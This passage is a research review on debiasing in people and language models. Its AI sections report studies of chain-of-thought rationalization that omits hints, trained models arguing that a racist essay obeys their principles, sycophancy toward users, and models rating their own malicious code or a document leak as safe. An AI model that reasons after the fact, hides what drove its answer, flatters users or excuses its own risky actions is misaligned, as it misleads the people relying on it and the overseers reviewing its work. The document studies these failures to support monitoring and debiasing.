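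Another set of probes predicted which option the hint had favoured. For Qwen3-8B, on general knowledge questions with an expert's hint, accuracy at the best layers fell during the reasoning and then rose again. At one of these layers, it was 99% at the start, in the middle it was about the 25% expected from guessing, and at the end it was 95%.

The probe's high accuracy at the start is expected, since the model has just processed the hint. At the end, the probe might have been detecting the upcoming answer, which is the hinted option in motivated and aligned responses. That can't be the whole explanation, because the probe could also recover the hint when the model gave a different answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin think the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer.

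The dip in the middle doesn't mean the model has lost the hint, because the hint is still in the prompt and the model can use it at any point. The activations at a particular word may also mostly represent that word. Finding information about the hint at the end doesn't show that the hint decided the answer either, since that information was there even when the model resisted the hint.

### Contradictory answers without a hint

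Most questions people ask models contain no planted hint. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for rationalization in ordinary questions by asking models to compare two things, then asking again with the two swapped. For example, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River is south of Salar de Arizaro and whether Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River, one of which must be true.

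The model answered no to the first version in 198 of 200 attempts, correctly reasoning that the river is in India and the salt flat is in Argentina, in the southern hemisphere. But it also answered no to the reversed version in 126 of 200 attempts. In one of these, it argued that places on different continents aren't south of each other in any meaningful sense. Each argument looks passable to a reader who hasn't seen the other.

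Arcuschin and colleagues used 4,834 such pairs to test fifteen recent models and one that had only basic training. They asked each question ten times, and counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model was right at least 50 percentage points more often on one version than on the other. The model also had to have a general bias towards yes or no on questions of that type, and its mistakes had to match that bias.

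By this standard, 13.49% of pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o-mini, 7.42% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the rate was 1.84% without extended thinking and 0.04% (two pairs) with it. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so these rates may not hold for newer ones.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a low rate of unfaithful pairs partly because it left some questions undecided. When Arcuschin and colleagues limited its thinking to 1,024 tokens, it gave at least one undecided response to 27% of the questions. With up to 64,000 tokens, this fell to 6.5%, and slightly more pairs were unfaithful. In some of these pairs, the longer reasoning contained invented grounds for answering yes or no to a question the model had left undecided under the lower limit.

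Contradictory answers can come from faulty recall rather than rationalization. Changing the order of two film titles might make a model recall a different release date for one of them. It would then reason correctly from a wrong date, which would be the actual cause of its answer. In the typical model, about half of the unfaithful pairs differed only in the facts the model cited, so faulty recall could account for many of them.

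Arcuschin and colleagues reply that the model changed its facts selectively, to suit the biased answer. But they had selected pairs in which the mistakes followed the bias, and a coherent argument for a wrong answer usually needs a wrong fact. The better evidence is the roughly 18% of pairs in which the model switched arguments without changing any facts, as with the river and the salt flat. Their probes could also partly detect the bias before the reasoning began.

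### Omitted causes, invented reasons and false calculations

The explanation for choosing Saturn contained no false statements, but it omitted the hint. Fact-checking would not have revealed the omission, so a researcher has to remove the hint and ask again to see whether the answer changes.

Unlike an omission, an invented reason puts a false statement in the text. If the model had written that a day on Saturn lasts eight hours, a reader could look it up. Steering has produced such inventions, including the claim that Lionel Messi plays basketball. But a false statement doesn't show that the answer came first, since models also make mistakes when they haven't already committed to an answer.

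*FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) similarly distinguishes post-hoc reasoning from reasoning that merely loses its connection with the question or the answer. A chain of thought with a gap in the middle may just be poorly reasoned.

False calculations are the easiest to spot but can be the hardest to explain. Suppose a pupil has to work out how many eggs fit in a box and then how many fit in six boxes. Each box holds 8, but she writes that it holds 7 and that the total is 42. She may have miscounted, or she may have seen 42 in the back of the book and divided by six. A teacher could find out by printing 54 there instead. If the pupil then writes that each box holds 9, she is working backwards from the answer.

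The same test would work on a model. If a user suggests different totals and the model changes the intermediate figure to fit each one, it is working backward from the suggested total. If the same wrong figure appears whatever the user suggests, it is probably an ordinary mistake.

Models can also claim to have done work that appears nowhere in the chain of thought. Arcuschin and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, a Putnam competition problem that asks for every positive whole number n for which 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. For n = 2, it tried one set of numbers, which failed. It then wrote that "after careful examination" there were no solutions for n = 2 or above, and gave the correct answer, n = 1.

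The written proof contained no careful examination. When the researchers showed the step to the same model in a separate conversation, it classified the step as invalid. The model could evidently recognize the gap, although this doesn't show that it registered the gap internally while writing the proof. When the researchers generated new solutions to problems where they had confirmed such shortcuts, 65% contained one again, so the gap was not just bad luck.

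### Justifying what training has rewarded

Training can also push a model towards an answer, but unlike a hint, it doesn't appear in the prompt. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) used reinforcement learning to train versions of Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, each with one of five tendencies. One version learned to recommend a smaller reward now over a larger one later, and another learned to comply with harmful requests. The researchers then gave each version a set of written principles requiring the opposite.

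As training went on, the models followed the principles less but increasingly argued that their answers were consistent with them. One model justified writing a racist essay by arguing that the anger it caused would raise awareness and help combat racism. The same effect appeared when the goal wasn't harmful. Models trained to prefer either safe or risky options found reasons to ignore principles that favoured the opposite.

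The training method may explain why this happens. In each round, the researchers generated sixteen responses to every prompt, then trained the model towards the highest-scoring one and away from the lowest. On the choices between rewards, a response scored well if it recommended the right option in the right format. Weighing both options fairly did not raise the score. This training produced a model that strongly tended to end with "take the money now", so when the principles favoured waiting, its reasoning had to lead to that answer somehow.

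The design may have exaggerated the effect. For the choices between rewards, the prompt told the model to state what it believed was the right response before going through the principles, which is practically an instruction to decide first and justify afterwards. When the prompt simply told the model to follow the principles, the trend was usually the same but less smooth.

Howe and Carroll had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rate how motivated the reasoning was on a scale from 1 to 5. One of the researchers independently rated 50 examples and was within a point of Gemini on 46. But human and model raters may both be more likely to call reasoning motivated when it ends in breaking the rules, and the ratings did roughly track disobedience. This kind of motivated reasoning can also mislead a model meant to check the answer.

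Howe and Carroll distinguish motivated reasoning from unfaithful reasoning. Suppose a model writes that money now is certain, that certainty serves the user's long-term interests, and that the principles therefore really require taking the money. This may accurately describe how the model reached its answer and still be a bad argument that it would never have produced without the training.

Newell and Shanks make a similar distinction about people. Someone may order spinach because she believes it is healthy, and believe this because of something her mother told her as a child. She can explain her order correctly without remembering what her mother said. Likewise, a model's reasoning may have produced its answer even if training made that reasoning likely. Checking whether the reasoning mentions the training won't show whether this happened, but researchers with a copy of the model from before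 the training can give it the same principles and see what it recommends.

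## Debiasing by delay and by hiding information

If the manager had never learned where Ruth studied, their shared university couldn't have helped her get the job. *Blinding* means keeping information that could bias a judgement from the person making it. It works even if nobody notices the bias or tries to resist it. But people often have the information before anyone thinks of hiding it, and then they are usually told to ignore it.

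### Telling people to ignore what they know

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, students read a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been. Students who didn't know how the war ended gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57%. Fischhoff ran this test with several events, giving most groups a false outcome. In all 24 comparisons, people showed *hindsight bias*, rating an outcome as more likely if they thought it had happened. The average difference was 10.8 percentage points.

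Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. The account mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". In one group of students, those who thought the British had won rated the relevance of this at 5.78 out of 7, compared with 4.11 among those who thought the Gurkhas had won.

Some of this could be sensible, since an outcome is evidence about what was likely to happen. Fischhoff therefore asked another 80 students to answer as if they didn't know the outcome. They still overestimated how likely it would have seemed. They probably couldn't tell how much the outcome had changed their reading of the account, so they didn't know how much to correct.

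Courts have the same problem in negligence cases, where they must judge a precaution by what the defendant knew before the accident. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, asked 76 students whether a city should pay someone to operate a drawbridge through the winter in case of a flood. Three quarters of those who considered this before any flood thought the risk was too small to justify the cost. Most of those who heard parallel evidence at a mock trial after a flood found the city negligent. In a third version, the judge warned participants about hindsight and told them to consider other possible outcomes. This made no significant difference, though an experiment with about 25 people per group could easily miss a modest benefit.

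Instructions to disregard information do sometimes help. Temple Law School's *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain* quotes a 2006 review by Steblay and colleagues of over 40 studies. Inadmissible evidence still affected verdicts after a judge told jurors to disregard it, but the effect was small. When the evidence favoured the prosecution, the effect was larger if the judge gave no reason for excluding it.

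*Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* reports a more successful correction. People who knew an outcome gave it a 59% probability on average, then lowered this to 49% when the researchers asked them to answer as if they did not know the outcome. That correction is about right for the group, but someone can get close to the right average by subtracting ten points from each estimate, without recovering what she would have thought about any particular case.

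Mazor et al. (2026) tested how well people can simulate not knowing something by having them play Battleship or Hangman while pretending not to know the answer. In Battleship, pretenders took about as many guesses as they did in real games, and other players couldn't tell the two apart, but their individual guesses made less sense given what they were supposed to know. In Hangman, they exaggerated their ignorance, making 2.8 wrong guesses per game compared with 1.9 in real games. People seem to have a good general idea of how they would behave without a piece of knowledge, but they get the details wrong.

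### Controlling what people see and when

A forensic examiner has to see both a crime-scene fingerprint and a suspect's to compare them, so neither can stay hidden throughout. *Linear sequential unmasking*, a procedure associated with the psychologist Itiel Dror, instead controls the order in which the examiner sees them. As *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* describes it, examiners study the crime-scene print alone and record its distinctive features before they see the suspect's print. They can then revise their first analysis only within limits, and they have to document any changes.

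In a linear approach, fingerprint examiners analyze the print from the scene before they see the suspect's. This makes circular reasoning harder, where an examiner notices a feature in the suspect's print and then finds it in a smudged print from the scene. In 2004, the FBI wrongly matched a print from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI's laboratory put more emphasis on a linear approach partly because an official review had found circular reasoning in that case.

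An expanded version of the procedure covers all the information an expert needs, and the expert sees the least biasing, most objective and most relevant information first. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* gives the example of a handwriting expert, who should examine the disputed document before seeing any of the suspect's handwriting.

In the experiments with numbers and moving dots, people who made a judgement halfway through a task responded less to later evidence. When evidence is unmasked in order, the same tendency could protect the examiner's reading of the crime-scene print from the influence of the suspect's print. It may also make a mistaken first reading harder to correct.

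Scientists can bias their results in a similar way when they choose how to analyse their data. *Preregistration* means recording the analysis plan before collecting the data. Mazor et al. preregistered a rule excluding anyone who found all the ships without a miss while pretending not to know their locations, which removed 20 people. If they had added the rule after seeing the results, readers might have suspected them of choosing it because it favoured their hypothesis.

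*Blind analysis* protects decisions that scientists can't plan in advance. Suppose physicists expect a measurement of 10. While they decide which faulty readings to discard, a computer adds a secret number, say 3.7, to the result. They see 13.9 and can't tell whether discarding a particular reading would bring the true result closer to 10. Once they settle on a method, they subtract 3.7 and report 10.2.

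Timing also matters when people have to justify a judgement to someone else. In a 1983 experiment on accountability, Philip Tetlock had people read the evidence in a criminal case. Those who didn't expect to justify their verdict gave too much weight to the evidence they read first. Telling people before they read the evidence that they would have to justify their verdict prevented this bias, but telling them afterwards didn't help.

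In their 1999 review, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock concluded that accountability encourages self-critical thinking mainly when people learn of it before forming an opinion and don't know what their audience thinks. People who have already committed to a position tend to put the extra effort into defending it. The personnel department asked the manager for a memo after she had chosen Ruth, so she was likely to write a defence of her choice. If the department had told her before the interviews that she would have to explain how she compared the candidates, she might have compared them more carefully.

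### Asking a model to forget

Developers would like to test language models' forecasting on events that have already happened, but the models may have read about those events in training. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked nine models 477 forecasting questions, some about events from before the models' training data ended and some about later ones. Without special instructions, the models did much better on the earlier events. Telling them to use only what someone could have known before January 2023 reduced this gap by 48%.

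To check whether the later questions were simply harder, the researchers compared two models on questions about the last three months of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2's training data ran to January 2025, while GPT-5.1's ended in September 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2 had an average squared error of 0.136, compared with 0.204 for GPT-5.1. On questions that neither model could have read about, GPT-5.1 was slightly better. So at least some of the gap came from knowledge that the instruction hadn't suppressed.

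A reader of the chains of thought would rarely have noticed this. In reasoning models, 98.8% of the chains did not mention later events, but these models had a larger gap than the others.

Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, measured this kind of failure more precisely by comparing a model pretending not to know something with a copy that really didn't know it. They used 65 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, in which "yes" always favoured the applicant. Each decision had eight versions, one for each combination of two genders and four races. A ninth, blinded version left out race and gender and referred to the person as "they".

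They recorded the log-odds of "yes" against "no", in units called logits, and calculated how far each answer was from the answer to the blinded version. A difference of 1 logit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. These are the average distances for GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model:

| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
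| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Consider only a redacted version, shown after the original | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the models' answers further from their blinded answers, and asking the models to imagine not knowing moved them furthest. But an answer can be far from the blinded one without being discriminatory. If a model's blinded log-odds are 2 and an instruction raises them to 7 for every group, the model treats all groups alike even though its answers are 5 logits from the blinded ones.

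Something like this seems to have happened. The instructions mostly reduced the differences between groups, though both models still favoured Black people under the first three. The redacted version removed any significant difference by race or gender. The instructions also often shifted the answers overall. Qwen, for example, became more likely to say "yes" under each of the first three.

Some of the distance may come from the wording. It is odd to ask a model what it would have decided without knowing someone's race or gender, and the question might change the answer even when the prompt mentioned neither. Adding the same question to the blinded prompts would measure this effect.

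A general shift can't explain everything, though. In a scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 originally favoured men by 0.67 logits, but it favoured women by 1.95 logits when it had to imagine not knowing. This looks like overcorrection, much like the extra wrong guesses in Hangman.

The redacted version probably failed to bring the answers close to the blinded ones because the original was still in the conversation. Telling a model to disregard a passage doesn't remove it from the context, just as telling a person to disregard something doesn't remove it from memory. But text in a model's context can be deleted.

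### Asking a copy that really doesn't know

Christian and Mazor gave the models a tool that sends a prompt to a fresh copy of the same model and returns its answer. GPT-4.1 used the tool 35% of the time when told to answer as if it didn't know the person's race and gender, 24% of the time when told to ignore them, and almost never when told not to discriminate. Its prompts to the copy never explicitly mentioned race or gender, but it sometimes left in a "he" or "she". Qwen made this mistake in most of its calls.

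The researchers then supplied correctly redacted calls themselves, along with the copy's answers. Both models nearly always adopted the copy's answer. Their responses moved closer to the blinded ones than under any other method, and no longer significantly favoured or disadvantaged any group.

This is less impressive than it sounds, since the copy's output was "yes" or "no" and the model only had to repeat it. A developer who trusts the copy could use its answer directly. But letting the original model decide shows when its answer differs from the blinded copy's, and Christian and Mazor found that this happened more often in a second experiment, on sycophancy.

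In one experiment, a user described a dispute with someone else, such as a roommate, gave both sides of the story and asked who was right. The researchers kept both stories the same but changed which one was the user's. This shifted GPT-4.1's log-odds by an average of 9.34 towards the user's side. When told not to be sycophantic, the model overcorrected and was biased against the user by 5.94.

The researchers blinded the copy by replacing "my side" and "their side" with labels such as "Person D" and "Person Q". GPT-4.1 followed the copy in 83% of cases when the copy agreed with the user and 76% when it didn't. Qwen's rates were 94% and 89%. The copy's answers made both models much less sycophantic, but some bias remained.

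Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic, because they had seen an unbiased answer and still sided with the user. The evidence doesn't establish that they did so knowingly. A model that leans towards the user and treats the copy's answer as one more piece of evidence will reject that answer more often when it disagrees with the user, whether or not anything in the model represents this as favouritism. The rejections are still useful for monitoring, because anyone can find them by comparing the two answers.

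Blinding works at least as well for models as for people. A person can't be blinded to something they already know, but a developer can create a blinded copy of a model at any time. The copy can't respond to a person's race or gender unless the prompt reveals it, which a name or address might do. Blinding doesn't help when the hidden information is relevant to the decision.

Unmasking information in order should also work for models. A model can analyse the crime-scene evidence before the prompt mentions a suspect, and if it doesn't know the suspect's identity, that can't affect its analysis. Developers could similarly have a model set its marking criteria before it sees any answers, but it could still reinterpret the criteria later, as Howe and Carroll's models did with their written principles. Accountability is less promising for models, because its effect on people probably depends on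 their not wanting to look foolish. A model told to expect scrutiny might only imitate a careful writer.

### Reasons before the answer

The usual way to delay a model's answer is to ask for its reasons first. *Thinking Out of Order* (2026) uses a typical pair of prompts. One requires an explanation under "Reasoning:" and then a number under "Answer:", and the other reverses the order. If a model writes from left to right, reasons written after the answer can't affect it.

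Giving reasons before a conclusion sometimes helps. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that a prompt designed to structure a model's reasoning about the car-wash question stopped helping when the model had to give its conclusion first.

On other tasks, the order makes little difference. *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) compared both orders on a fact-checking test. Giving the justification before the verdict raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 69.7% to 72.5%, but lowered Qwen3-8B's from 89.5% to 88.0%.

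The same paper tested LLaDA-8B, a *diffusion language model*, which fills in blanks throughout a text over many steps instead of writing from left to right. Whichever order the prompt specified, LLaDA settled its verdict in the first few steps and filled in most of the justification afterwards. Forcing it to deliberate longer helped slightly at the lowest setting and not at all at higher ones. At the highest, its accuracy fell from 86.2% to 71.9%.

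Reasoning before answering can even increase errors. In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), a model that could process images had to pick the one true statement from a set. Answering first cut its error score from 0.092 to 0.050. The paper suggests that when a model reasons first, its own discussion of a false statement may influence the model's choice. In a version built on another model, 3.2% of the reasoning-first responses ended before giving an answer, but excluding them hardly changed the comparison.

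*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that models judging other models' responses generally became less reliable on easy comparisons when they had to give a verdict without an explanation. On hard comparisons, weaker judges often got much worse, but a few of the strongest held steady or improved slightly.

Delay seems to help a model when it can use the extra text to compute its answer, even if that text is meaningless. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found that some models are more accurate on certain tasks when filler, such as a row of dots, separates the question from the answer. The models use the extra positions for computation. Filler placed before the question doesn't help, presumably because the model has nothing to work on yet.

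A delay does not help a model, because it computes nothing between messages and is in the same position if it receives the same text tomorrow. Sleeping on a decision may help the manager, who could think of something overnight or calm down.

Delay also can't remove an inclination that a model has before it writes its first word. On some tasks, probes could predict the model's answer almost perfectly at that point, and any reasons it then writes may just support that answer. Asking for reasons first gives the model a chance to change its answer, but doesn't make it weigh the reasons fairly.

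### Starting a fresh conversation

People often ask a colleague to check their work because they have trouble seeing their own mistakes. A developer can get a similar check by moving a model's work into a new conversation. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate how correct or risky an action was. The action appeared either as the model's own earlier output or in a new conversation, where the user presented it.

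Models often rated their own actions more favourably in the original conversation than in a new one, especially when the actions were bad. In one test, models reviewed code that implemented malicious instructions planted in its files. They were five times as likely to approve it when it appeared as their own. On ordinary coding tasks, their ratings distinguished working code from broken code with an AUC of 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 in a follow-up message, and 0.89 in the same reply as the code. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation and 0 in the original one.

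Telling a model that it had written something had little effect on the bias. The bias was much stronger when the model had just produced the action itself, and weak or absent when the researchers substituted someone else's work. Tests that use ready-made examples can therefore make a model look like a better judge of its own work than it is. Giving models more room to reason didn't consistently reduce the bias, which also suggests that delay can't replace removing the source of the bias.

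A new conversation doesn't guarantee a good review. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts, then had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. The scores below combine the share of errors it found with the share of its reports that were right:

| Review | Score |
|---|---|
| New conversation, work only | 28.6% |
| Same conversation, first review | 27.1% |
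| New conversation, work and original instructions | 23.8% |
| Same conversation, second review | 21.7% |

Only the difference between the top and bottom rows was statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper reported a clear advantage over all three alternatives. Song later excluded one run of the ordinary self-review because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the results files. After that exclusion, the advantage over a single self-review disappeared.

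Song's test may also understate the value of a new conversation. Song planted the errors, so the model wasn't reviewing its own mistakes, and Khullar and colleagues found the strongest bias when models judged their own output. It is safest for a developer who wants a second review to start a new conversation for it. The new conversation contains no earlier answer to bias the model, but the model has the same training, so it may still miss the same errors.

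### Removing earlier answers

Starting a new conversation discards all the information from the old one. A developer can instead delete only the model's earlier answers. Hiding Gemma's first answer removed its bias towards that answer, but also made it change its answer too easily when given opposing advice.

Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, hid models' earlier replies from them in longer conversations. In one test, users revealed a mathematics problem a piece at a time. Models tend to do badly when problems are presented this way because they guess at missing details and try to answer too soon. Replacing their earlier replies with a placeholder recovered some of the lost accuracy.

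The researchers also looked for mistakes that carried over in real conversations. In one conversation, a user asked for code that used one method of simplifying data, then later asked for a different method. The model kept a setting from the first method, which caused a bug. When the researchers removed the model's earlier reply, it wrote correct code.

Another model judged that GPT-5.2 had wrongly carried something over from its earlier replies in 104 of 729 replies. Huang and colleagues took the 96 cases in the three most common categories, replaced all of GPT-5.2's earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, and generated new responses. The judge found no carryover in any of them. Conversation length alone therefore can't explain the carryover, but the result was partly guaranteed, because a model can't repeat a mistake from a reply that has been removed. The new responses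 could still have had other faults.

When Huang and colleagues deleted the whole conversation except the latest message, response quality fell substantially. Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary worked better than deleting it, and often better than keeping the full text. A summary can preserve the model's conclusion without the argument for it, though that conclusion may be wrong.

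*Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) found something similar in agents that repeatedly try to improve a solution. After the early stages, agents that kept their six or so most recent attempts in full set a new best score on 10.2% of attempts. Condensing the history so that the agent could see more past attempts raised this to 12.0%. Another method of shortening the history used about as much text but reached only 9.7%. The differences are small, but they suggest that an agent benefits from a record of what it has tried and how well each attempt worked. The manager could likewise keep the candidates' test scores and throw away her notes on why Ruth deserved the job.

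## Debiasing by reconsideration and by training

Once the manager has chosen Ruth, it is too late to hide where Ruth studied. The employer can still ask the manager to think again, or train her to choose better next time. But thinking harder doesn't seem to be enough. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) found that it matters what people think about.

Researchers asked people general knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome, and had them estimate how likely their answer was to be right. People are usually overconfident on such questions. When they say they are 90% sure, for example, they are right only about 75% of the time. In one experiment, 200 people chose an answer, then wrote down a reason supporting it, a reason against it, or one of each, before stating their confidence.

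Writing a reason against their answer improved people's *calibration*, or how well their confidence matched their accuracy. Writing a supporting reason made no difference, presumably because people were already thinking of one. Writing one of each had no significant effect, perhaps because the opposing reason often just qualified the supporting one. People also found it hard to argue against themselves, and 11 of the 66 who had to give only opposing reasons wrote mostly supporting ones.

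These people may not have weighed the opposing reasons properly even when they found some. In another experiment, Koriat and colleagues had people list every reason on both sides and rate the strength of each. Calibration improved markedly. But people's confidence in an answer correlated strongly with the strength of the first reason they gave for it (0.66) and not with the strength of the first reason against it (−0.02). Koriat and colleagues suggest that looking for opposing reasons lowers confidence in general. That helps people who are overconfident on average, but it doesn't help them tell which of their answers to drop.

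### Considering the opposite

In *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984), people judged evidence on social issues or tested their impressions of someone's personality. Getting them to consider the opposite possibility reduced bias more than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* (Axt and To, 2024) describes one such prompt, which asks people whether they would have thought as highly of a study if it had reached the opposite conclusion.

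A supporter of the death penalty probably thinks she is already being fair, so an instruction to be fair gives her nothing new to do. The prompt gives her a specific comparison to make. If she criticized a study for covering only a few states, she can ask whether she would have made the same criticism if the study had found that executions deter murder.

It isn't clear why considering the opposite works. Axt and To discuss one possible explanation, that people settle on a view midway between two possibilities. If so, the method would also weaken views that were right to begin with. They also review a study in which considering an alternative explanation helped only if people found the alternative believable.

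The effects can be small. In *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, participants rated a supplier after seeing a high figure that tended to raise their ratings. Considering the opposite lowered the average rating for cost from 6.21 to 5.75 but did not significantly change the rating for service.

Asking for too many counterarguments can make the bias worse. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, in *When Debiasing Backfires*, used the story of the British and the Gurkhas from Fischhoff's work on hindsight. They told most of their participants who had won, then asked some of them to list ways the war could have ended differently. Everyone estimated how likely the actual outcome would have seemed beforehand:

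| What participants knew and did | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Did not know the outcome | 48% |
| Knew the outcome, listed nothing | 58% |
| Knew the outcome, had to list 2 alternatives | 54% |
| Knew the outcome, had to list 10 alternatives | 68% |

People asked to list ten alternatives came up with almost nine on average, but found it difficult. Sanna and colleagues think the participants took this difficulty as a sign that the war could hardly have ended any other way. Listing two alternatives didn't significantly reduce hindsight bias, so the experiment is stronger evidence that asking for ten does harm than that asking for two helps.

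The later items on a long list might instead have been weak and made the whole case look weak. But in a follow-up, *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, the backfire disappeared when people attributed the difficulty of producing the list to their own lack of knowledge. This supports the original explanation, since that attribution would not make a weak list stronger. Koriat and colleagues may have avoided the problem by asking for all the reasons people could find without setting a number. Their participants gave about three per question.

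### Warning people about mistakes

Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2018), in *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, tested whether a warning helps people notice that someone has swapped their choice. They showed 119 students four films of minor crimes and asked them to pick each culprit from a set of photographs, or say he wasn't among them. Two days later, the students had to explain their decisions as if to a judge, but the researchers had changed two of the four decisions. Some students first read a warning that "procedural errors can occur" when witnesses identify suspects. Others read a warning only after giving their explanations, and the rest received none.

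Students objected to 19% of the changes at the time. By the end of the study, after the researchers told them that changes were possible, they had identified 61%. None of the warnings significantly increased this final percentage compared with no warning.

The early warning may have helped students object sooner. By the researchers' estimates, students who had read it objected to about 31% of the changes at the time, compared with 14% in each of the two groups who read a warning later and 19% in the group with no warning. The difference was statistically significant for the two 14% groups but not for the no-warning group, even though none of the three had read a warning at that point. The evidence for earlier detection is therefore weaker than the paper's title suggests.

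The changes showed up more in the students' confidence than in what they said. Their confidence fell from 69% to 44% after a changed decision, but only from 71% to 66% after an unchanged one. Even if the students who objected had started with average confidence and lost all of it, they would account for only about 13 of the 25 points, so some who said nothing probably became less sure too. Asking witnesses how confident they are may reveal more mistakes than warning them would.

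### Training people to avoid bias

In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) tried to reduce bias by training people instead of changing the task. They randomly assigned people to play an hour-long computer game or watch a half-hour video. Players searched for a missing neighbour, made decisions that tended to elicit several biases, and then received feedback on their mistakes. The video explained the same biases and suggested ways to avoid them.

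The game reduced confirmation bias by 1.09 standard deviations immediately afterwards and 0.58 two months later. The video reduced it by 0.38 and 0.26 at the same points. The study had no untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from taking similar tests more than once, but that can't explain why the game did better than the video.

Right after training, people who had watched the video recognized and named biases better than people who had played the game, although the game reduced bias more. A person can therefore learn to describe confirmation bias without learning to avoid it. The game may have reduced bias more because it gave players practice with feedback, but it was also longer than the video.

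It is harder to show that training affects decisions outside the laboratory. In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019), 290 business students acted as the leader of a racing team and decided whether to race on a cold day. The possible winnings favoured racing, but a student who compared two graphs would see that the engine was almost certain to fail at that temperature. The case was part of their normal coursework, and nobody connected it with the game, which only some students had already played.

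Of the untrained students, 72.2% chose to race, compared with 58.8% of the trained ones. Sellier and colleagues write that training made students 29% less likely to make this mistake, but their percentages give a reduction of 19%. Students also chose their own training dates instead of being assigned them at random, and those who trained early scored higher on a test of reflective thinking. The effect remained when the researchers controlled for these scores, and when they looked only at students who had trained within a few days of the case.

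In their written justifications, trained students gave fewer arguments for racing than untrained students did, an average of 1.45 compared with 2.07, and this difference statistically accounted for the effect of training. Sellier and colleagues take this as a sign that training made students less one-sided in testing their ideas. But they acknowledge that the students may have written the arguments to justify decisions they had already made. In that case, students who had decided to withdraw would have written fewer arguments for racing, whatever their reason for withdrawing. Trained students also gave temperature no more attention in their justifications than untrained students did, although it was the key to the right answer.

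Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021) reviewed the research in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* and found twelve studies that tested people at least two weeks after training. Only one of them tested whether the benefit carried over to a realistic task of a different kind. They judged the evidence insufficient to show that such training improves decisions in real life. Expertise often fails to carry over too. According to Axt and To, weather forecasters judge the chance of rain very accurately but are more overconfident than students on general knowledge questions.

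The evidence now includes *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025), which combined 54 randomized trials with 10,941 participants. Longer courses also look promising. *Critical Thinking Classes Can Debias Reasoning* (2026) reports on a semester of training that included practice in recognizing when a rule applies. Compared with students in other philosophy classes, trained students showed reductions of more than 0.8 standard deviations in four biases, lasting up to 16 months. The training didn't reduce the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of reds in roulette makes black more likely on the next spin.

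### Asking a model whether it is sure

The simplest way to make a language model reconsider is to ask "Are you sure?" This sounds like a request to check the answer, but it also hints that the user thinks it is wrong. A model that changes its answer may have found a mistake or may just be deferring to the user. Gemma's tendency to give opposing advice too much weight makes the second explanation plausible.

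Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. The user then asks "Are you sure?" after every answer. The model corrects 30% of its 20 wrong answers, a gain of 6, but abandons 15% of its 80 right answers, a loss of 12. Its score falls from 80 to 74, even though it was twice as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one.

In general, if a is the share of answers that were right, c the share of wrong answers that the challenge corrects, and h the share of right answers that it overturns, then

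new accuracy = a − ha + c(1 − a)

The challenge helps only if c/h is greater than a/(1 − a), where c is the rate at which the model corrects wrong answers, h is the rate at which it abandons right ones, and a is its accuracy before the challenge. The ratio c/h must therefore exceed 4 at 80% accuracy and 19 at 95%. The same challenge would raise a weaker model's accuracy from 50% to 57.5%. An indiscriminate challenge becomes more likely to do harm as models improve.

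The changes still help identify which first answers are more likely to be wrong. Assuming the wrong answers that the model didn't correct stayed the same, 12 of the 18 answers it changed (67%) had been right at first, compared with 68 of the 82 it kept (83%). The user should generally stay with the first answer, but the changed answers are the best ones to check by some other means.

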